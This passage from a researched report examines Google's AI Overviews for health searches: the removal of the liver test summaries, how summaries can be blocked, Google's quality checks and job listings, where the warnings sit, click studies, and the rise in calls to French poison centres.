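The removal probably applied in both Britain and the United States. TechCrunch and Gizmodo are American, and the UK editor-in-chief of Tom's Guide ran that site's check. But none of the three outlets said where it ran its searches.

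After the removal, people who asked the liver question could still get an AI answer because Google offered to send the question to AI Mode. The excerpts Gizmodo saw could also have included a single range with no explanation. In some of TechCrunch's searches, the top result was the Guardian's article about the removal, which would have warned readers about the problem while it stayed at the top.

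### The cancer and mental health answers

AI Overviews that experts had called "completely wrong" and "really dangerous" were still available for cancer and mental health topics, the Guardian reported, according to DRWF. Google defended them by repeating its points about reputable sources and prompts to seek professional advice, as Mexico Business News reported in *Google Pulls Some AI Health Summaries After Accuracy Concerns*. Google also says it shows a summary only when it has high confidence in the summary's quality, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* (2026). This is weak support for the remaining summaries, because the same rule had allowed the liver summary to appear.

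Google described the pancreatic cancer summary in the present tense when defending it to Tom's Guide, so it was probably still appearing then. The vaginal cancer summary also stayed, but without the error about Pap tests.

No one has published a before-and-after check of the psychosis and eating disorder answers, but in a two-minute test in early 2026, the charity Mind found faults similar to those it had reported in 2025.

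Google continued to show summaries for searches about serious illness. In August 2026, McPhee searched for "what to do when I get blood cancer" and got a 270-word summary, with a note that AI responses may include mistakes. Much of it came from Blood Cancer UK's website. McPhee was writing about lost web traffic and didn't say the summary was wrong.

Google's reason for withdrawing the liver answer and keeping the others is unknown. The liver answer may have been harder to defend, because it listed normal ranges without saying which group of people they describe, whereas Google could point to American hospitals that give advice similar to its pancreatic cancer answer. The liver answer may also have been easier to switch off, since questions about normal ranges are narrow and predictable, while people describe psychosis in many different ways.

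### What Google's statement leaves out

Google replied, "We do not comment on individual removals within Search". In its statement, it didn't confirm a removal or name a policy that the liver summary might have broken.

Google also hasn't said how many queries the change affected. The Guardian confirmed two removals, which it could spot because it already knew what those searches used to show. The true number could be much higher, because nobody outside the company would have noticed other removals, such as those for related wordings, unless they had recorded the results beforehand.

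Google also hasn't disclosed which countries and languages the removal covered, or how long it lasted. Gizmodo's search on 13 January is the last of these checks with a definite date. On 29 January the British Liver Trust wrote that Google had "adjusted" its summaries about liver blood tests, and its chief executive, Pamela Healy, was pleased to see "improvements" in them. Those words suggest the summaries had been rewritten rather than removed. But the charity may have worded this imprecisely, or the summaries may have come back in a different form by then.

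### Two ways to block a summary

Google hasn't described how it withheld the liver summaries. It could have blocked exact wordings or a type of question, and the comparison below of how each would work is therefore inference.

To block summaries for exact wordings, an engineer adds those phrases to a list. The system withholds the summary for any query that matches one of them. This is quick and affects no other searches.

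To withhold summaries for a type of question, the system uses a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. The classifier scores how likely a query is to ask what counts as a normal liver test result, and the system withholds the summary if the score reaches a chosen threshold. This can catch wordings that no engineer thought of, but also harmless questions that look similar.

The table shows how both methods handle four wordings. The phrase list contains only the two queries for which the Guardian reported that Google had removed AI Overviews. The scores are invented for illustration.

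| Query | Phrase list | Classifier score | Threshold of 0.8 | Threshold of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" | Withheld | 0.98 | Withheld | Withheld |
| "lft reference range" | Shown | 0.90 | Withheld | Withheld |
| "is an ALT of 50 normal" | Shown | 0.65 | Shown | Withheld |
| "why do liver test ranges differ between labs" | Shown | 0.75 | Shown | Withheld |

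The first three queries could all bring up a falsely reassuring answer. The phrase list stops only one of them. At a threshold of 0.8, the classifier stops two but misses the one about an ALT of 50. The person asking it already has a test result and may be about to decide whether to see a doctor.

A threshold of 0.6 stops all three, but it also withholds the answer to the harmless fourth query. A good summary for that query would give the context that the British Liver Trust wanted readers to have. No threshold handles all four queries correctly with these scores, because the harmless one scores higher than the one about ALT. A real classifier could easily make this mistake, since the harmless query contains the words "liver test ranges" and the one about ALT doesn't mention the liver. Better training might correct the scores for this pair but leave similar errors in other pairs.

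Engineers could add more phrases to the list, but the number of wordings grows quickly. Five ways to ask for a range ("normal range", "reference range", "normal values" and so on) combined with five names for the tests make 25 phrases. If each can stand alone or end with "UK", "for women" or "over 60", there are 100. Misspellings, questions about a single enzyme and searches in other languages add more.

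For this question, withholding too many summaries seems a smaller mistake than showing a misleading one. A reader who gets no summary still has the ordinary results, whereas a falsely reassured reader may skip a follow-up appointment. The balance could be different for health searches as a whole, because a rule broad enough to catch every risky query would also remove many correct answers about colds and sprained ankles.

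Google appears to have used a list of blocked phrases, because the Guardian found that summaries disappeared for two nearly identical questions but remained for the abbreviated versions. A classifier that didn't recognise "lft" would have produced the same pattern. Google does have broader controls, and in May 2024 it changed the conditions under which health summaries appear. A stricter test of the summary's quality could also have removed it for some wordings and left it for others.

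Someone could help to distinguish between these explanations by writing 50 new wordings of the liver question, running each several times, and comparing the results with those for similar questions about kidney or thyroid tests. If only a few fixed phrases produced no summary, the likely cause would be a list of blocked phrases. If nearly all the liver wordings produced no summary but the kidney and thyroid questions still produced them, Google would probably have blocked the type of question. The test would have been useful only in January 2026, before Google changed its systems again.

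### How the charities reacted

The charities welcomed the change but thought it far too small. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust called it "excellent news", but her bigger concern was that it was "nit-picking a single search result", which Google could shut off without tackling AI Overviews for health as a whole. The summaries that remained for "lft" searches supported her point.

Sue Farrington, chair of the Patient Information Forum, called the removal "a good result" but "only the very first step". She said there were still too many inaccurate health summaries and that Google should direct people to well-researched information and offers of care. Removing a misleading summary does not direct readers to either, so they must find a better answer themselves, which Farrington noted many people already struggle to do.

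The British Liver Trust credited the change to the charities' joint work, which Google hasn't confirmed.

By November 2026 the charity, now named Liver UK, had signed the Patient Information Forum's open letter to Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI (Liver UK, 2026). The signatories ask for safety standards for AI-generated health information and for monitoring of its effects on patient safety and health inequalities. Hebditch said there were "currently no consistent safeguards" to ensure that AI answers come from reliable sources. Liver UK also cited a figure that six in ten UK clinicians have had to correct AI-generated misinformation. That figure covers AI tools in general, so it doesn't show whether Google's summaries had improved since January.

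### The end of "What People Suggest"

In March 2026 Google confirmed that it had dropped another AI feature from health searches. "What People Suggest" used AI to sort comments from sites such as Reddit, Quora and X into themes. Google launched it in March 2025 on mobile phones in the United States, according to TechSpot, and gave the example of a person with arthritis who wants to know how others with the condition exercise.

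The feature carried a different risk from an AI Overview because it presented its content as the experience of other patients. A summary could accurately report what patients recommend to each other and still contain bad medical advice. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Officially Removes "What People Suggest" Health SERP Feature* (2026), Google had argued that people value hearing from other patients alongside expert information.

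Google told the Guardian that it had "turned down" its What People Suggest feature "months ago as part of a broader simplification of the search results page", and that the decision "had nothing to do with the quality or safety of the feature". It also said it had shared the simplification publicly. When asked where, a spokesperson pointed to a November 2025 post, *Here's an update on our efforts to simplify the search results page*. The post announces the end of some rarely used features that added little value, but it doesn't name them. Schoon, in *Google scraps 'What people suggest' feature*, noted that it never mentions What People Suggest.

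Several reports of the closure also mentioned the removal of the liver summaries two months earlier, but there is no evidence that the removal led to the closure. If Google was already phasing out the feature in November 2025, the Guardian's January articles can't have caused the decision. The exact date the feature disappeared isn't public, so outsiders can't confirm Google's account. Google had received the charities' 2025 report before then, but its complaints were about AI Overviews.

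Google was still adding AI to some of its health information. News that it had closed What People Suggest came as the company held its annual health event, The Check Up, where it announced an AI-powered "Ask" button for some health videos on YouTube, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Removes 'What People Suggest,' Expands Health AI Tools*. Google also said Search would continue to lead people to forums where patients describe their own experiences.

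### Drug advertising in AI Overviews

Google used to bar healthcare ads inside AI Overviews and AI Mode, though they could still appear elsewhere on the results page. PPC Land reports that the same policy excluded finance and gambling ads. Google gave no reason in its documentation, but PPC Land infers that the company considered misinformation more dangerous on health questions than on ordinary shopping.

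The company began to relax this in 2026 with a small test of healthcare ads in AI Mode. Ginny Marvin, who speaks for Google to advertisers, confirmed that the test covered English-language searches in the United States, according to Search Engine Roundtable. The first phase excluded ads with text disclaimers. EMARKETER's *Healthcare ads enter Google's AI Mode in limited test* notes that this ruled out drug ads that must disclose risks and side effects.

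In October 2026 Google extended its advertising tests in AI Overviews and AI Mode to "certain pharmaceutical products". *Google Ads For AI Mode & AI Overviews May Show Pharmaceutical Drugs* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes the company's statement to the trade magazine Adweek, which reported that the products include prescription drugs. The test runs only in the United States, and the advertisements appear in sections labelled "Sponsored". Schwartz looked for examples and found none, so the test may be small.

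Google told Schwartz that it had not recently changed its policy on drug ads and had only expanded where they can appear. The older restrictions therefore seem to remain. One requires advertisers to be certified by Google before they can target searches for prescription drug terms, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Updates Medicines Policy Regarding Prescription Drug Terms* (2025) explains. The published details don't cover how an ad in an AI Overview will show a drug's side effects, which matters because the earlier test excluded ads with disclaimers.

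Nothing links the drug test to the Guardian's investigation, but it is relevant to one of the charities' fears from 2025, that health summaries would eventually carry advertising for "wellness" products. Prescription drugs are more tightly regulated, but in both cases a company pays to appear beside what looks like neutral medical information. Even with a label, a reader may not notice where a summary of treatments ends and the advertisement begins.

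Advertising could also give Google a financial reason to show summaries on health searches. The size of that incentive is unclear because Google can also sell advertisements around its ordinary results. If those advertisements earned as much, Google would lose little by withholding a summary. There is no evidence that advertising influenced which summaries Google kept in January, nine months before the drug test began.

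British users may soon see more advertising in Google's AI answers, though probably not for prescription-only medicines, because British law bans advertising them to the public. *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google plans to bring ads in AI Mode to the UK in the last quarter of 2026.

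## Google's quality checks and its search for engineers

In January 2026, Google defended its health summaries partly by saying that its own clinicians had reviewed the disputed examples. It has described other checks elsewhere, including paid human raters, automated scoring, feedback from readers and removals under its content policies. Most of these measure how well the whole system works, so they can miss a dangerous answer to a single question.

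### Human raters

About 16,000 people rate Google's search results, according to the company's *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2023), an overview of the programme. Outside companies employ them, and they must pass a test on Google's instructions. To test a proposed change, Google typically takes a few hundred searches and shows raters the results with and without it. The raters say which version they prefer and why. Google may also try the change on a small share of real users, usually 0.1% or less at first, and record what they click and whether they abandon their searches. Data scientists, engineers and product managers then decide whether to launch it.

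According to Google's *AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search* (2025), the company used its raters and side-by-side comparisons to test AI Overviews before launch. It also used red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail.

The raters' full instructions, Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), set a strict standard for Your Money or Your Life topics, such as the symptoms of a heart attack. To earn "Highly Meets", the best rating available for most queries, a medical page must be accurate and reflect well-established medical consensus, unless the person searching clearly wants another view. The guidelines also warn that a short answer to some of these queries could mislead. Raters can give incorrect information the lowest rating, "Fails to Meet".

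Google's last known update to these guidelines was in September 2025. Haynes (2025), a search consultant, noticed three new examples in which raters assess an AI Overview. Google said the update made "no change to our rating guidance", according to Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples* (2025). Raters may therefore have been scoring the summaries before the update.

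A careful British rater could have caught some of the errors that charities found. Raters must judge results on behalf of people where they live. In one example in the guidelines, an Australian pest control company shown to someone in Illinois gets the lowest rating. By the same logic, a British rater should mark down a summary that lists migraine medicines British patients can't get.

The liver answer would have been harder to catch. The guidelines call for raters with experience using the web, knowledge of the instructions and practice, but don't mention medical training. A rater who looked up the numbers might have found the same ranges on Mayo Clinic's website and approved them. Raters also score the quality of a linked page separately, without considering the query, so Mayo's page could score well even if the summary left out the page's sentence about adult men.

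Google states that no single rating can directly affect how a result appears. It combines raters' scores to measure how well its systems work, and uses them as examples of good and bad results to improve those systems. One rater's low score for the liver answer therefore wouldn't take it down, and could influence later answers only indirectly.

Combined scores can also hide rare errors. A change that improves 180 of 300 answers and makes 20 worse would look like a success even if one of the 20 could lead a patient to stop treatment. The sample may also contain no dangerous answers. If one health summary in 1,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 300 has a 26% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.999^300).

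### Automated scoring

Google's job listings mention "autoraters", programs that score answers automatically. The listings don't explain how these work, but such programs are often language models that compare an answer with its sources or a list of criteria. They can check far more answers than people can, and may detect claims that the linked pages don't support. They would be less useful for checking the liver answer if its numbers matched its sources. An autorater built on a model similar to Gemini might also make the same mistakes.

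When errors are rare, even a good autorater raises many false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 summaries were dangerous, an autorater that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would flag 585 summaries, of which only 90 (about 15%) would be dangerous. If Google withheld all 585, readers would lose 495 safe summaries.

In July 2026 Google dismissed an outside accuracy study partly because the study "uses one AI to grade another", according to The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026). The same objection applies to Google's autoraters if they are language models, although Google could reduce the problem by regularly comparing their scores with human judgements.

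### Feedback and policy removals

Anyone can click a thumbs-down icon below an AI Overview, choose "Report a problem" and describe the error. Google receives the search and its results along with the report. John Mueller of Google said the company groups most search feedback to find general improvements and doesn't use it to fix individual results, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *How Google Search Uses Your Feedback Submission* (2025). He said feedback on particular features sometimes brings faster results, which may apply to AI Overviews.

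Feedback works best for mistakes that readers recognise, such as the advice to put glue on pizza, because a patient who believes a false reassurance has no reason to report it.

Removal for policy violations is the only check that clearly acts on individual summaries. Google's systems are designed to block summaries that break its policies, and the company says it acts on those that get through. In a blog post on the May 2024 errors, Google (2024) described violations as content that is "potentially harmful, obscene, or otherwise violative". False reassurance about liver disease is potentially harmful, but Google hasn't said whether a summary breaks its policies if every statement is accurate but important context is missing.

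Google's published rules leave this unclear. Google says AI Overviews follow its general search policies and some of its policies for features such as featured snippets. But Common Sense Media found no mention of AI Overviews or AI Mode when it looked at Google's collection of search content policies in 2026.

In the same 2024 post, Google wrote that it doesn't simply fix queries "one by one" but works on updates that help with many searches. Its handling of the liver searches looked more like a fix for individual queries.

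### Review by clinicians

Google's clinicians have medical knowledge that raters and engineers may lack, so they could notice a wrong test, a missing warning or advice that is unsafe for a particular group of patients. But Google told Business Standard and other outlets only that its clinicians had "reviewed what's been shared with us", which describes a response to complaints. IBTimes UK reported more broadly that the clinicians review health-related content. That may be true, but Google's quoted statement doesn't establish that a clinician sees any health summary before the public does.

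The result of such a review depends on whether Google asks the clinicians to check each statement or to consider what a patient would conclude from the whole answer. Google's verdict of "not inaccurate" suggests that the review focused on individual statements.

Google hasn't disclosed how many clinicians took part, what they specialise in or whether any practise in Britain. British experience would matter for the answers about pancreatic cancer and Pap tests.

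The table compares the checks. Some entries are inferences from Google's general descriptions.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss | Effect on a single answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | Obvious errors, poor sources, advice for the wrong country | Rare errors, missing medical context | None directly |
| Autoraters | Claims that the linked pages don't support | Errors in the pages, advice unsafe for the likely reader | Unknown |
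| Reader feedback | Mistakes that readers recognise | False reassurance | Usually none, sometimes a faster fix |
| Policy removal | Content that Google judges harmful | Errors that Google doesn't detect or hear about | Removes the summary |
| Clinicians' review | Medical errors, missing warnings | Answers that nobody sends them | Unknown |

### The December 2025 job listing

In December 2025 Google advertised for a senior software engineer to join its AI Answers Quality team in Cambridge, Massachusetts. A job board run by AnitaB.org, an organisation for women in technology, dates the listing to 11 December, about three weeks before the Guardian's first article. The trade site Search Engine Roundtable covered the listing in *Google Hiring AI Answers & Search Quality Software Engineer* (2026) on 6 January, five days before the Guardian reported the removal of the liver summaries.

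The Guardian's January articles therefore can't have prompted the listing. Google had received the charities' complaints by July 2025, but the listing doesn't mention them or health. It shows only that Google was recruiting, and whether the company filled the post isn't public.

Google wanted someone with five years of experience in the programming language Python. The engineer's duties would include:

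- training the language models behind the answers
- "determining if summaries are appropriate to be displayed"
- investigating responses to find out what went wrong
- building and improving autoraters
- running live experiments and guarding against regressions, which are changes that break something that used to work.

For the second duty, an engineer would more plausibly build or adjust the software that makes the decision than work as an editor, because nobody could read every summary before it appears. The listing also says that investigations should lead to improvements "on a systematic level". An engineer looking into the liver answer, for example, might find that the model tends to drop qualifications when it turns a page into a list. They could then improve many searches at once by training the model to keep qualifications, adding a test for missing ones to an autorater, or stopping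 summaries from appearing for questions about normal ranges.

Some news coverage misdescribed the job as fact-checking. The closest duty in the listing is to investigate responses and find out why they went wrong. The listing doesn't mention verifying individual answers before people see them. Tech Newsday's *Google hires engineers to fact-check its AI search answers* (2026) stated that Google was hiring "specifically to verify AI responses". The Kazakh news site El.kz gave a similar account and credited it to Bleeping Computer.

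Tech Newsday also interpreted the listing as a concession that the answers weren't reliable enough. The listing is weak evidence for that, because Google would need such engineers to maintain the product even if its answers were already reliable. Google had publicly admitted in May 2024 that some summaries were inaccurate.

The same job board listed a more junior vacancy on the team, Google's *Software Engineer, Search, AI Answers* (2025), with the same date. That engineer would also help decide which summaries to show.

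### Health work in the 2026 listings

In a later job listing, *Senior Software Engineering Manager, Search AI Quality and Protections* (2026), Google sought a manager for more than 20 engineers. The job is in the Search Intelligence Trust team, which develops safeguards, improves models and refines ranking for "high-stakes queries involving health, civics, and finance". Its work covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and ordinary search results.

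Five days later, Google's *Senior Software Engineer, Generative AI, Search Health* (2026) appeared on the job board. This engineer would work on the accuracy, tone and style of answers in AI Mode. In June, Google's *Software Engineer III, AI Answers Quality* (2026) advertised another job on the general quality team.

| Posted | Job | Products named | Mention of health | Main quality work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
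| 11 December 2025 | Senior engineer, AI Answers Quality | AI Overviews, AI Mode | None | Models, display decisions, autoraters |
| 11 December 2025 | Engineer, AI Answers | AI Overviews, AI Mode | None | Models, display decisions, live experiments |
| 3 April 2026 | Senior manager, AI Quality and Protections | AI Overviews, AI Mode, ordinary ranking | A main focus, with civics and finance | Safeguards for high-stakes queries |
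| 8 April 2026 | Senior engineer, Search Health | AI Mode | In the job title | Datasets, autoraters, accuracy and tone |
| 5 June 2026 | Engineer, AI Answers Quality | None | None | Measurement, live experiments, regressions |

Google therefore seems to divide responsibility for health answers between at least three groups: a general answer quality team, a trust team for high-stakes topics and a health team. These groups also work with Gemini's developers. This lets specialists concentrate on health, but any of the groups could be responsible for a problem like the liver answer. The listings don't show which of them handled it.

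Google didn't ask for medical training or mention working with clinicians in any of the five listings. The engineers may still work with clinicians, since job advertisements leave out much of a team's daily work. The April listings appeared three months after the removal and contain no reference to it. Google may have been expanding its health work or replacing people who had left.

### What Google has not published

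Google doesn't appear to have published an error rate for its health summaries. Its claim that "the vast majority" of AI Overviews are accurate could mean 90% or 99.9%, which would be 100,000 or 1,000 errors per million summaries. Google probably has more precise figures, because it says it constantly measures the quality of AI Overviews, including their factuality, and reports "major gains" without giving numbers.

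The clinicians' findings are also missing from the public record, as are raters' scores for health summaries and any comparison of autoraters with doctors.

One overall error rate would not be enough to judge the health answers, because it would count a wrong date in a hospital's history the same as a wrong drug dose. Results would be more useful if Google grouped them by country and by how much harm an error could do, and explained how it chose the queries and who graded the answers.

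Google raised similar details when it criticized the outside study in July 2026, objecting to the AI grader, errors in the benchmark and questions that didn't reflect real searches. It then told The Deep View that AI Overviews clear "the same high-quality bar" as its other search features, but didn't provide the information outsiders would need to test that claim in the same way.

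## Health warnings and how readers use the summaries

When Google defended its health summaries in January 2026, it said they included advice to consult an expert. In February the Guardian reported that Google showed no health warning when a summary first appeared on the page.

### Where the warning appeared

An AI Overview usually opened as a short passage with a "Show more" button. Gregory found that only people who clicked the button could see the warning, which appeared below all the extra text in a smaller, lighter font. The warning described the content as informational, told readers to consult a professional for medical advice or a diagnosis, and ended with "AI responses may include mistakes."

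Google didn't deny any of this, but a spokesperson said it was wrong to suggest that the summaries don't encourage people to see a professional. The spokesperson said the summaries' own text often mentions seeking medical attention "when appropriate", in addition to the disclaimer.

That reply covers two safeguards, a standard disclaimer and the advice within a summary, which depends on what Gemini writes for that query. If the model leaves out the fact that people with serious liver disease can have normal test results, it may also leave out the advice to see a doctor. Agnoli and colleagues cite an audit of baby care and pregnancy searches in which most summaries lacked basic medical safeguards.

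Pat Pataranutaporn, who studies how people interact with AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the Guardian that a warning can interrupt readers' automatic trust. He said readers need that interruption because AI models still invent facts and because people misjudge their own symptoms or leave out important details. Sonali Sharma, a Stanford researcher, argued that a summary at the top of the page feels complete, so readers are reassured and stop before reaching the warning. She added that the summaries often mix correct and incorrect statements, which people new to a subject can't tell apart.

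Gina Neff of Queen Mary University of London blamed the design, which she said puts speed before accuracy. Tom Bishop of the blood cancer charity Anthony Nolan wanted the warning to appear first, in the same size type as the rest of the text.

These arguments are reasonable, but none of the four critics cited a test of whether moving the warning would change what people do. A general warning would also have done little to correct the answer about liver blood tests, because people looking up a blood test have usually seen a professional already and need the context the summary left out.

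### Changes to the design

Google has since changed how much of a summary people see. In January 2026 it announced that "Show more" would take mobile users into AI Mode, and by April it was testing the same change on desktop, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Testing Jumping To AI Mode Directly From AIOs ON DESKTOP* (2026).

In August Google confirmed that some summaries now open in full without a click. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Pushing Searchers Into AI Mode, Drops Show More Button* (2026) describes a much longer answer, with a box for follow-up questions, that pushes the ordinary results far down the page. Google said it expands summaries on topics where its systems determine that the full answer is most useful. It cancels the expansion if the person has already started to scroll past.

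Neither account mentions health warnings. With the new design, readers no longer have to click to reveal the warning, but if Google still places it at the end, they must scroll through a long answer to find it. McPhee's search about blood cancer that month returned a note that AI responses may include mistakes, so Google hadn't dropped its warnings altogether.

### How often people click

If a summary omits a qualification, readers could find it by opening another page. Two American studies, one observational and one experimental, measured how often people do this.

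Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the browsing of 900 US adults who let the Pew Research Center record it in March 2025. In April, they collected the results pages for the same searches to see which had AI Overviews. When a page had an AI Overview, people clicked a source cited in it on only 1% of visits. This may be a slight undercount, because the researchers recorded at most three cited links per summary.

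Searches that produce summaries may differ from those that don't, which could explain part of the gap in clicking. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for the length and form of each search and for differences between individuals. People were also more likely to end their browsing session after seeing a summary, but this link was much weaker for searches that began with a question word, as many health searches do.

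*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) gives stronger evidence of cause and effect. In its experiment, 1,065 Americans installed a browser extension on their desktop computers for two weeks. The extension left Google unchanged for 396 of them and hid every AI Overview from another 374, moving the other results up. It sent the rest to AI Mode, but many of them dropped out or found ways around it. More than 95% of participants in the first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure whether anything had changed.

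| Measure | With a summary | Without a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues: visits with a click on a search result | 8% | 15% |
| Chapekis and colleagues: visits that ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |
| Agarwal and Sen: clicks to outside websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Agarwal and Sen: searches with no click to an outside website | 72% | 54% |

In the experiment, the summaries cut clicks to other websites by 38%. A revised version of the paper puts the reduction at 39.8%, according to PPC Land. The comparison covers only searches for which Google had produced a summary, so both groups were making comparable searches. When there was no summary for the extension to hide, the two groups clicked about equally often.

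Nearly all of the effect came from hiding summaries at the top of the page, where more than 80% of them appeared. Hiding one there raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search, while hiding one lower down made no difference. Position may not explain this difference, because Google chose where each summary went and may put them at the top for different kinds of questions. The effect was somewhat stronger among older people and those comfortable with AI.

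Both studies covered all subjects, and neither reported separate results for health. Frightened patients may check more pages than people looking up a film, although the health charities' reports of lost traffic suggest that many don't.

Fewer clicks do harm only if the summary is wrong or leaves out something on the page the reader would have opened, such as Mayo Clinic's sentence about adult men. In the experiment, people with and without summaries were equally satisfied with their searches and found information equally easily. But satisfaction doesn't show whether a summary misled anyone, since a falsely reassured person may also be satisfied.

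### How far people trust AI health answers

Surveys give very different figures for trust, mainly because their respondents and questions differ. KFF (2026), an American health policy organisation, polled 1,343 US adults in February and March. Of those who had used AI tools for physical health advice in the past year, 69% trusted them a great deal or a fair amount to give reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who hadn't. People who already trust AI are more likely to use it, so the gap doesn't show that using it builds trust.

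The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in April 2025 that 63% of US adults considered AI-generated health information reliable, but only 8% called it "very" reliable. In *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, Raynes and Maese report a Gallup survey in which only 4% of people who used AI for health information strongly trusted its accuracy.

People also use AI answers they don't trust. In a Canadian Medical Association survey, about half of respondents used ChatGPT or Google's AI results for health information, but only 27% trusted AI to get it right, according to CP24 (2026), a Canadian news outlet.

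Some of this use resembles the liver case. KFF found that 19% of all US adults had used AI in the past year to explain a medical test, a lab result or a diagnosis. Among people who had used AI for health, 28% said a major reason was that they had received results before they could discuss them with a professional.

Most of these surveys asked about AI in general or about tools that people choose to open. AI Overviews appear whether or not the searcher wants them, and BMJ pointed out that most people who search Google for health information never chose to consult an AI system. In KFF's poll, 68% of adults had used a search engine for health information, about twice the share who had used an AI tool. Some people may not notice when a search engine shows them AI output. In the Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*, 13% of respondents weren't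 sure how often they come across such summaries.

Trust in AI Overviews could be lower than these surveys suggest, because many readers didn't ask for one. Or it could be higher, because readers trust Google and so trust whatever appears at the top of its page.

### Whether links and warnings make a difference

Links could make a summary more convincing even if nobody opens them. Agnoli and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people take citations in AI answers as a sign of credibility, and worry that this could mislead readers about the quality of the advice. Only 1% of visits lead to a cited page, so few readers would discover that a link didn't support the text.

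The two studies of clicking can't confirm this. Chapekis and colleagues recorded page visits but not beliefs, and Agarwal and Sen hid the whole summary, so their results can't separate the effect of its links from the effect of its text. Chapekis and colleagues also note that a phone may show no sources until the reader clicks "Show more".

In the audit by Agnoli and colleagues, 17.6% of summaries for high-risk questions had no links, compared with 6.4% for low-risk questions. If links raise trust, some readers who notice that they are missing might be more careful.

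The effect of warnings is just as uncertain. A prominent warning might persuade a reader to call a doctor, or it might become so familiar that readers stop noticing it. It could also reduce trust in correct answers, including advice to go to hospital.

An experiment could settle much of this by randomly giving people the same health summary with or without links, and with the warning at the top, at the bottom or missing, then asking what they intended to do next. It would need to include both accurate and misleading summaries, because a warning that made people ignore both equally would be of little use. Agarwal and Sen's extension suggests that researchers could run such a test during ordinary searches, though showing misleading medical advice to real patients would be unethical.

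### From a missing qualification to a missed appointment

Suppose a doctor asks a man with type 2 diabetes to come back to discuss his blood test. The man sees an ALT of 38 on his results and searches for the normal range. The summary at the top of the page gives 7 to 55, with no mention that people with advanced liver disease often have normal results. He concludes that his liver is fine and cancels the appointment, where his doctor would have suggested a scan.

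Each step in this example is plausible, but researchers have measured only the first two for AI Overviews.

| Step | Evidence | Measured for AI Overviews? |
|---|---|---|
| He sees the summary first | More than 80% of summaries in Agarwal and Sen's experiment were at the top | Yes, across all subjects |
| He opens no other page | Summaries cut clicks to other websites by 38% | Yes, across all subjects |
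| He never sees the warning | Gregory found it below the full text, after a click | Its position, but not how many people read it |
| He believes the range applies to him | Surveys find moderate trust in AI health answers | No |
| He cancels the appointment | Some people say they have skipped visits after using AI | No |
| The delay harms him | Liver disease can progress while results stay normal | No |

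A confident tone could matter most at the fourth step. A plain list of numbers has no "may" or "usually" to make a reader pause. Google's evaluators trusted its experimental summaries more when the text sounded human, but they were judging answers for Google, not making decisions about their own health.

The evidence for the fifth step is what people report about their use of AI in general. Raynes and Maese estimate that about 14 million US adults, or roughly one in twenty, have skipped seeing a health care provider after using AI. Some of them probably didn't need the visit. In KFF's poll, 58% of people who had used AI for physical health advice said they followed up with a doctor or another provider, which gives a professional the chance to correct a mistake. Younger adults were the most likely to use AI and then not follow up.

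### The French poison centres

AI answers can also alarm people who are in no danger. Google launched AI Overviews in France in July 2026. *Manger du moisi, c'est grave?* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report published by Noovo Info, describes a surge since then in calls to the country's poison centres from worried people who had consulted AI. Callers ask, for example, whether they can eat a yogurt that is a day out of date, or a salad that had a slug in it.

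Jérôme Langrand, who runs the Paris centre, told AFP that its workload rose suddenly after the launch, at times by more than 100%. In at least half of calls, people mention consulting Google, ChatGPT or a similar tool. Some apologise for calling about something they thought minor, and explain that the AI frightened them and gave them the centre's number.

In July and August, calls rose by 22% in Toulouse, 33% in Lyon, 51% in Bordeaux and 78% in Marseille. Katharina Von Fabeck, who runs the Marseille centre, said the increase there had recently reached 140%. Her staff get about 40 calls an hour between 6.30pm and 10pm. The centre has a single line, which hospital doctors also use when a patient in a coma urgently needs an antidote. Von Fabeck warned that delays could have serious consequences for such patients.

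The figures come from the centres' statements to AFP, not from a published study. The timing supports Langrand's view that AI Overviews played a large part, because ChatGPT was available in France long before July. But AFP doesn't give the period used for comparison, and calls about poisoning can vary with the season. It also doesn't separate people who had read a Google summary from those who had asked a chatbot. The centres could distinguish them by asking callers which tool they used and what answer they got.

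Many of the answers seem to have been too cautious rather than false. *ChatGPT напугал, Google перестраховался* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian summary of the French coverage, describes AI tools that send people to toxicologists at the slightest uncertainty. It adds that poison centres are reluctant to discourage calls in case they miss a real poisoning.

On 14 October the association of French poison centres asked the health ministry for €2 million a year to cope with the calls. The ministry told AFP that solutions were under study. The centres are considering a recorded message asking people without symptoms to call back during office hours, and fuller advice on their websites. AFP also reported that Google, Mistral AI and the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude had been sent letters asking them to improve their answers. None of the companies had replied by 26 November.

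The French experience complicates the case for stronger warnings in Britain. If every health summary began with advice to contact a professional, some patients would get help sooner, but doctors and helplines would also hear from many people who didn't need them. The charities have asked Google to send people with critical queries to NHS-approved content, which depends on its systems distinguishing critical queries from trivial ones. A more useful warning would specify when to call, for instance after swallowing a particular substance or if certain symptoms appear.

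### Evidence of injury

The Guardian's February article, the charities' published evidence and the OECD's entry do not identify any patient injured by one of the disputed summaries. Some members of the Patient Information Forum reported effects on their users, but the forum published no details.

This is only weak evidence that the summaries have harmed no one. A person whose liver disease is diagnosed years later may not remember a search, and the summary they read will probably have changed. Tracing an injury to a summary would require a copy of the text, proof that the patient acted on it, and a medical judgement that acting differently would have helped.

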